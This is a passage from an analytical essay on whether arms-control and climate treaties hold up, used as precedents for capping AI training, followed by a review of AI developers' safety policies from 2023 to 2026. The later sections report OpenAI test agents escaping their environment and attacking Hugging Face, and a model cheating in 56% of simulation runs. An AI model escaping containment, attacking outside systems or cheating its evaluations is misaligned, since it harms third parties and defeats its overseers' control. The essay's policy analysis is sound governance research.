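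While the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was in force, the major naval powers largely stopped competing in battleships and competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number a navy could have. Navies built cruisers up to the size limit, and some Italian and Japanese ships exceeded it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped total cruiser tonnage for the three largest navies. Under Article 23, most of its provisions were to expire at the end of 1936, the same end date as in the Washington treaty, and the parties had to meet in 1935 to frame a successor. They met as required, but Japan walked out in January 1936 when the others refused it naval parity.

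Japan also prepared for the end of the limits while they were still in force. In 1934 its naval staff requested a design for the battleship *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons, and builders laid down the ship in November 1937. Because the treaty restricted building but not design, this is a precedent for Finke's worry that developers would spend the last years of an AI limit preparing to surge.

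Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936 with an *escalator clause*, which let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. They used it in 1938 to raise the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Because this trigger loosened a limit, the three countries could respond to Japan without abandoning their agreement.

The simplest rival explanation for the Washington treaty's success is that its limits suited everyone at the time. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that accepting a smaller fleet would also oblige the Americans to shrink theirs. Once Japan's leaders stopped believing the bargain favoured them, they left. Those interests can explain both the restraint and the exit without reference to the treaty's form. They explain less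 well why Japan waited until after the treaty's expiry date to start its giant battleship.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Between November 1958 and September 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons, although no treaty forbade testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. He said he would renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress, including on inspection. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped too.

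The promise not to test nuclear weapons was informal and conditional, and it became looser over time. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing, but said it would give advance notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. Nobody had settled whether a test by France, an American ally outside the talks, would count as a Western test. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited French tests to justify its own.

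Relations worsened when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and again with the Berlin crisis of 1961. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have started while it was still keeping its promise not to test. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

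The Berlin crisis might have ended a formal treaty as well. The moratorium may also have lasted as long as it did because all three countries had just finished large series of tests and needed time to study the results. Forgoing tests was easy in 1958 but became harder each year as untested designs accumulated. A pause in AI training might similarly be easiest to accept just after each side had finished a large run, so its early success would be weak evidence that it would last.

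Negotiations continued after the moratorium collapsed, and in 1963 the same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

### Two treaties with no end date

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one. The treaty was meant to keep both countries vulnerable, so that neither would be tempted to strike first or to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Finke compares the treaty to an AI limit because each side voluntarily restricted future technology as well as existing weapons, and gave up a possible advantage over the other.

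The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events, a ground for withdrawal that the Limited Test Ban Treaty also included. It survived some serious disputes. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that a broader reading of the text would permit tests of new kinds of defence. The Soviet Union built a large radar where the treaty prohibited one, admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

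President George W. Bush's administration first tried to persuade Russia to set aside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty jointly, then gave notice of US withdrawal in December 2001. Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, and cited the changes since the Soviet collapse. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on missile warheads that had never entered into force.

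The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, a long time for a limit on a military technology, but for much of that period defences worked so badly that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to build them. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. The treaty may have restrained the two countries least in the decades when they found it easiest to comply. The commitment was also weaker than its unlimited duration suggested, because either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events justified doing so.

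The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar withdrawal clause, with three months' notice. It has 189 parties, and Finke reports that none has ever left. But the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party, until defectors exposed the programme, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The lack of withdrawals therefore doesn't show that the convention has worked better than the ABM Treaty. The convention has no inspections. The United States rejected one proposal for them partly to protect companies' proprietary information, an objection that AI developers would probably share.

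A state that wanted to build missile defences forbidden by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had to withdraw, because satellites could detect radars and interceptor sites. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can develop the weapons secretly without leaving. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of restraint where breaches are easy to conceal, as they might be under a cap on AI training runs. Most members of the convention may never have wanted biological weapons anyway.

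### A trial period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise to pursue disarmament, while all other members promise not to acquire any. The treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

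The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a fixed term until a 1995 conference made it permanent without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East, but they lost the bargaining power that the fixed term had given them. Several later review conferences ended without an agreed document, and many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers have made too little progress on disarmament. A state that expects to be the weaker party to an AI cap might therefore prefer to keep the renewal date.

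NPT members can also withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal, the United States offered North Korea oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its nuclear programme. After the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

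The United States and many other countries do not accept that North Korea left the treaty lawfully, and the United States treats it as still in violation. This has made little practical difference. North Korea's first withdrawal notice shows that a withdrawal clause can give a state leverage even if it doesn't leave, because the threat of leaving helped North Korea obtain the 1994 deal.

No other state has withdrawn. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people feared in the 1960s, and the treaty may be part of the reason. But many members lacked the means or the desire to build a bomb, and others relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want nuclear weapons, never signed. As in the dispute over the International Monetary Fund's charter, it is hard to tell how much the treaty changed its members' behavior and how much it only attracted states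 that were already willing to comply.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme example of the same problem. It bans the weapons outright and forever. A member must give 12 months' notice to leave, and if it is at war when the notice ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Yet no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed it.

### How the last limits on American and Russian arsenals expired

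The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, limited American and Soviet nuclear forces for 15 years. Inspectors could visit at short notice and watch some missile factories around the clock. Its eventual successor, New START, let each side deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two governments signed it in 2010 for ten years. The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021.

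The war in Ukraine put New START under strain. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance, and a month later Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits, but neither could any longer confirm the other's compliance.

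New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep its limits temporarily if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China's was growing. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant described the two countries as having no arms control treaties, unwritten understandings or negotiations.

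Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and officials expected little from the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three governments promised talks on preventing proliferation and reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first because each has more than 5,000, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

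The treaty might not have survived even without an expiry date. Either side could have withdrawn on three months' notice, and inspections had ended years before the treaty expired. The growth of a third country's arsenal also gave the United States a reason to leave that was unrelated to the form of the commitment.

An expiry date changes what happens if governments do nothing. In a treaty with no end date, the limits stay until one government decides to end them and takes the blame, whereas fixed-term limits lapse unless both governments act, and either can let that happen without formally leaving. New START made this worse by permitting only one extension, after which the parties needed a new agreement. A five-year cap could avoid that problem by renewing automatically unless one state objects, though its terms might still need updating.

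### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political agreement, not a treaty, although the UN Security Council endorsed it. The main limit on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years. The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep were to last 15 years. Some of the remaining sanctions were to end after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

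That last provision is unusual. Finke surveyed the main arms control and ozone treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The Iran deal, which the survey did not cover, at least tied some sanctions relief to an inspector's finding.

The deal also had an automatic penalty, known as *snapback*. A participant that believed another had seriously broken the deal could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the old sanctions, as they could with new ones.

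The first major shock to the deal came in 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States and reimposed American sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. He objected that the limits were too weak and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. The expiry dates, which had helped make the deal acceptable to Iran, gave opponents in Washington another reason to abandon it. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. It cited a paragraph that let a party stop performing its commitments if other parties' serious breaches remained unresolved.

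Snapback let the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, but it did not protect Iran if the United States left. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that the country had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before the option was due to expire.

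The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. This chronology comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, reproduced in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The IAEA still could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or whether Iran had diverted any, but this does not prove that it had.

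The events of 2026 show why the drafters wanted snapback. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. After a similar report in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Unlike snapback, an enforcement process that requires a fresh decision each time depends on relations among the great powers at the time.

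The automatic penalty worked as intended, but it didn't bring back the limits or the inspectors. Iran may now leave the NPT as well. Members of its parliament have registered ten proposals to do so, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reports that in November 2026 the head of parliament's security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly, but it also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying the government had not decided to leave.

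American party politics may explain the deal's failure better than its design does. One president made the deal without the Senate's consent, and the next had campaigned against it. A ratified treaty would have been politically harder to abandon, but the Senate would probably have rejected it.

### The ozone treaties

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, when scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying atmospheric ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The convention committed its parties to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

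The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bound industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund to help cover their costs of complying.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits this quickly because of its adjustment procedure. Most treaty changes bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years. Under the protocol, the parties can change the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after they receive formal notice. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a country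 that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment and ratification.

A party to the Montreal Protocol can leave on one year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but none has. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The authorities there took action, and emissions fell again. Scientists discovered this breach without inspecting factories, an advantage that inspectors looking for a secret AI training run would not have.

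The Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits probably helped, since a treaty fixed at the 1987 level would have allowed half the emissions to continue. But the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, was developing substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop production. The protocol also restricted CFC trade with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. With cheap substitutes, trade restrictions and a fund for developing countries, a less flexible treaty might have succeeded too.

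### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The climate treaties began with a framework convention in 1992 that set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave industrial countries fixed targets, which together would cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30% of that amount. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge. It is legally required to submit one every five years, but not to achieve it.

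| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 192 parties, of which 37 countries had targets in the first period | 194 parties, all expected to make pledges |
| Compliance | All 36 countries that stayed in met their targets, nine with the help of purchased credits | 57 parties had submitted new pledges by September 2025, seven months after they were due |
| Withdrawals | Canada, in 2012 | United States, in 2020 and again in 2026 |
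| Notice | One year, after the first three | One year, after the first three |

Kyoto's perfect compliance record shows why compliance is a poor measure of restraint. Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries could meet their targets without doing anything because their industry had collapsed after 1990. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew two weeks before the end of the commitment period and so escaped the penalty. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

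Japan and Russia stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but refused new targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The penalty for missing a first-period target had no force against a country that could refuse a second-period target. The amendment that set the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The Paris Agreement covers far more of the world's emissions, including those of China and India. But seven months after the latest deadline, only 29% of its parties had complied, and even if every country kept its pledge, the agreement would probably miss its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. This matches the laboratory results, in which individual pledges were easy to make and usually modest.

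The comparison between Kyoto and Paris does not isolate the effect of fixed targets. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind industrial countries but exempt developing ones, so the United States may have rejected Kyoto because developing countries had no targets rather than because the targets were rigid. It later left Paris twice, although Paris let it choose its own pledge. Solar and wind power also became much cheaper between the two agreements, which made ambitious pledges easier to offer in 2015.

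### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Form of the promise | Main shock | What the parties did | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Numerical limits to 1936, two years' notice | Japan's expansion in China | Japan ended it at the earliest date | The limits suited Japan until its aims changed |
| Test moratorium | Informal and contingent | Berlin crisis | The Soviet Union resumed testing within days of saying so | The pause cost little just after large test series |
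| ABM Treaty | Unlimited, six months' notice | Soviet collapse, new missile threats | The United States withdrew | Defences had not been worth building |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited, three months' notice, no inspections | Cold War rivalry | The Soviet Union cheated secretly, and nobody left | Most members did not want the weapons |
| NPT | 25 years, then unlimited | North Korea's nuclear programme | The members extended it, and North Korea left | Most members lacked the means or motive to build a bomb |
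| New START | Ten years, one extension | War in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal | Inspections stopped, and the limits expired | Either side could have left anyway |
| Iran deal | Limits with different end dates, automatic sanctions | Change of American president | The United States left, then Iran exceeded the limits | American party politics |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited, adjustable by vote | Discovery of the ozone hole | The parties tightened the limits | Substitutes were cheap |
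| Kyoto Protocol | Fixed targets for set periods | American refusal to ratify | Canada left, and others declined new targets | Developing countries had no targets |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited, self-set pledges | Changes of American president | The United States left twice, and many pledges were late | The pledges required little |

The ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol have more in common than the table suggests, although they seem to show that rigid treaties break and adjustable ones last. Both have unlimited duration and a withdrawal clause. The ABM Treaty could also be adjusted, as the 1974 protocol showed, but only if both parties agreed. When the United States wanted to build national missile defences, Russia refused to change the treaty.

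An adjustment procedure can overcome a refusal if a majority can outvote the objector. That is possible with nearly 200 parties but not with two, so the two states in the example cap could not copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure directly. They would need to agree on a formula in advance or let a third party, such as a scientific panel, change the cap. Governments might accept this more readily for refrigerants than for a technology they consider vital to their security.

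The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that ozone loss was dangerous and that substitutes for the chemicals causing it were coming. That agreement could explain both why they accepted binding votes and why they stayed, so the voting rule itself may not have kept them in the treaty. Rivals with less in common might insist on a veto and then fall out, whatever the treaty's text allows.

With so few cases, chance alone could produce the pattern. If every treaty had a 50% chance of surviving for 30 years, regardless of its form, a group of four adjustable treaties would have more survivors than a group of four rigid ones about 36% of the time. These ten cases also differ in the number of parties, the ease of inspection, the military stakes and the price of alternatives, so there are nearly as many possible explanations as cases. They are not a random sample either. Historians write about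 them because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and a treaty that changed nothing is less likely to be included.

The histories are better evidence about how a clause affects the *timing* of an exit, because the dates are on record. Six withdrawals in these cases were from treaties that required notice: Japan's from the Washington treaty, the American exit from the ABM Treaty, North Korea's from the NPT, Canada's from Kyoto and the two American exits from Paris. In five of the six, the government waited out the full notice period, which it probably would not have done if the clause had no influence on it.

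A notice period helps the remaining parties only if they can use the time. Japan took about four years to build the *Yamato*, which entered service seven years after Japan gave notice, so the other navies could respond. Finke found that one AI developer had built a frontier data centre in about four months. At that speed, a state that gave a year's notice could prepare during the year and exceed the cap on the day it stopped applying to that state.

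## How AI developers' own commitments have held up, 2023 to 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI models, so nobody can yet study how states behave under one. But several developers have published promises to test their models, protect them and in some cases stop training them. These promises date only from 2023, and a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, so they are weak evidence of how long a treaty would last. Their record does show what happened when a model approached a threshold its developer had written down in advance.

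### How an if-then safety policy works

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind most of these policies. A developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

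Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to ensure that determined users reliably failed to get such advice, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it couldn't do both, it should not even store the model.

An if-then promise can appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Those who expect the danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect the promise to require little more than testing.

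The test for dangerous capabilities is the weakest part of developers' commitments. The ideal experiment would measure whether novices could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but no one can run it. Developers instead give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

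Models also improve between tests, so a developer needs to act before a model reaches the threshold. If the relevant capability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months has to act once a model is within a factor of 1.7 of the threshold, and one that tests every six months has to act within a factor of 2.8. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

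### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Their promises included adversarial testing of models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and publicly reporting what their models could do. The commitments did not specify conditions that would trigger further action, or require any company to stop developing or releasing a model.

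At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise to publish had a deadline and was easy to check, but the strictness of the promise to stop depended on the thresholds each company chose.

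Even the simpler promises led to disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it had kept them. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version that the public could already use counted as a release.

### What the compliance scores measure

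*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. Companies received credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

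A company that published nothing about its excellent security would also score zero, so those zeros don't show that the companies had left their weights unprotected. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives rivals little reason to hold back, so low disclosure matters even if the companies were complying in private.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what twelve companies had promised after the Seoul summit, not what they did. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the failure to specify which capabilities would make the company pause.

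A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. OpenAI scored 83% on a set of fairly undemanding promises, much as Kyoto's perfect compliance record partly reflected targets that some countries met without trying. Neither study covers 2026, when the promises to stop first came under pressure.

### How rivals' conduct became a condition

The first policies from the three leading developers differed in how much they left to judgement. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI's, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, did not match specific safeguards to specific capabilities. If safeguards weren't ready, the company could pause development or take other precautions,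 such as more precise tests.

| Developer | Original promise to stop | Later condition on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe |
| OpenAI | No further development of a model whose risk is still critical | 2025: may lower safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
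| Google DeepMind | Hold development or take other precautions | 2025: adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |

Exceptions based on rivals' behavior were narrow at first. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. By October 2024, the policy included a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

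OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the condition into the main text. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

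OpenAI's provision resembles an escape clause that requires a justification instead of a payment, except that OpenAI judges its own justification. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but the least careful developer then determines the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and a reckless competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet that requirement, and so could every other developer with the same clause.

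OpenAI presented the new framework as stricter, promising "stronger requirements" for deciding that safeguards were good enough (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), but critics disagreed. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause on competitors, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the standard for safeguards was too vague to show how much assurance would be enough.

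### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, went further. It took effect on 24 February and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Of the recommendations for the industry, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations:

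- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety and delay until it does.

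"Highly capable" is a demanding condition because it currently means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

Neither promise applies if one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether it is. That is when a race is most likely. The requirement that *every* competitor be safe is also hard to meet. If four close competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making their case convincingly, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

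The promise to match competitors resembles the "I will if you will" message in Reischmann's experiments, but in those experiments a computer collected the players' promises and carried them out together. Anthropic instead requires strong evidence that its competitors already have a convincing case for safety. If every developer adopted only that clause, they could all wait for the others to go first.

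Anthropic gave its reasons in a separate announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case, and governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

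Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy also had successes. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for some models without being certain that they had crossed the threshold. A trigger can therefore work under uncertainty if the safeguards are not too burdensome. Anthropic says that these were not, but that stopping training might be. It also says the policy made its teams build better filters to block help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

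Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. Gan's two-state model gives this some support, since limiting only the leader raised global risk when the follower kept racing. But every developer can make the same argument at once, and each can sincerely believe the world is safer with itself in the lead.

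In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the point of a rule is to bind oneself against later temptation, yet a board member quoted by Semafor welcomed an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic removed the promise shortly before it expected the promise to become burdensome. That fits time inconsistency, but it also fits a developer that learned something, because the original policy had depended on a hope that other companies and governments would follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

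Anthropic had already softened another part of the policy before the pause pledge. In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, much like the triggered cap. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that trigger into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests and preparation, because it had come to believe that the capability, at the level first considered, did not need the stricter safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. This may have improved the assessment, since fixed tests can miss new dangers, but outsiders could no longer work out the result for themselves. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, faster than any treaty between states would change.

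### When a model reached OpenAI's threshold

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

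Several outside experts thought the attack had met that description, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026). Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that, on a plain reading, it had, but he saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold. It later placed a different model at the Critical level and called it the first, so it had evidently not placed the research model there.

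That different model was Astra, which had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security controls and a pause limited to work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads its condition for ending the halt, which lasts until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" for the Critical level. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped while OpenAI wrote and tested those standards. On a lenient reading, OpenAI only had to specify them, and it announced the new controls the day after reaching its conclusion about Astra, so the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. The framework would still have required safeguards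 that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether safeguards meet that requirement.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never tried to cheat in a simulation based on the July incident,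 while Sol had tried in 56% of runs. These are substantial improvements if the tests are sound, but OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and judged the result.

The written threshold affected what OpenAI did. After concluding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI began monitoring every case in which the model used tools, including those outside training and testing. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It's hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway after the July attack.

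An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in hacking, one level below Critical. For large-scale internal use of a model at that level, the framework lists safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself among its requirements. Critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they applied only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk, not in its list of requirements. Treaty drafters could avoid this kind of dispute by putting every condition next to the duty it limits.

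### Who chose the other pauses, and what ended them

Developers showed most of their restraint in 2026 without a threshold requiring it. Around the beginning of April, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking abilities, according to Gizmodo. The thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking, so managers apparently made this decision themselves. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed.

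The table covers the main pauses that followed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

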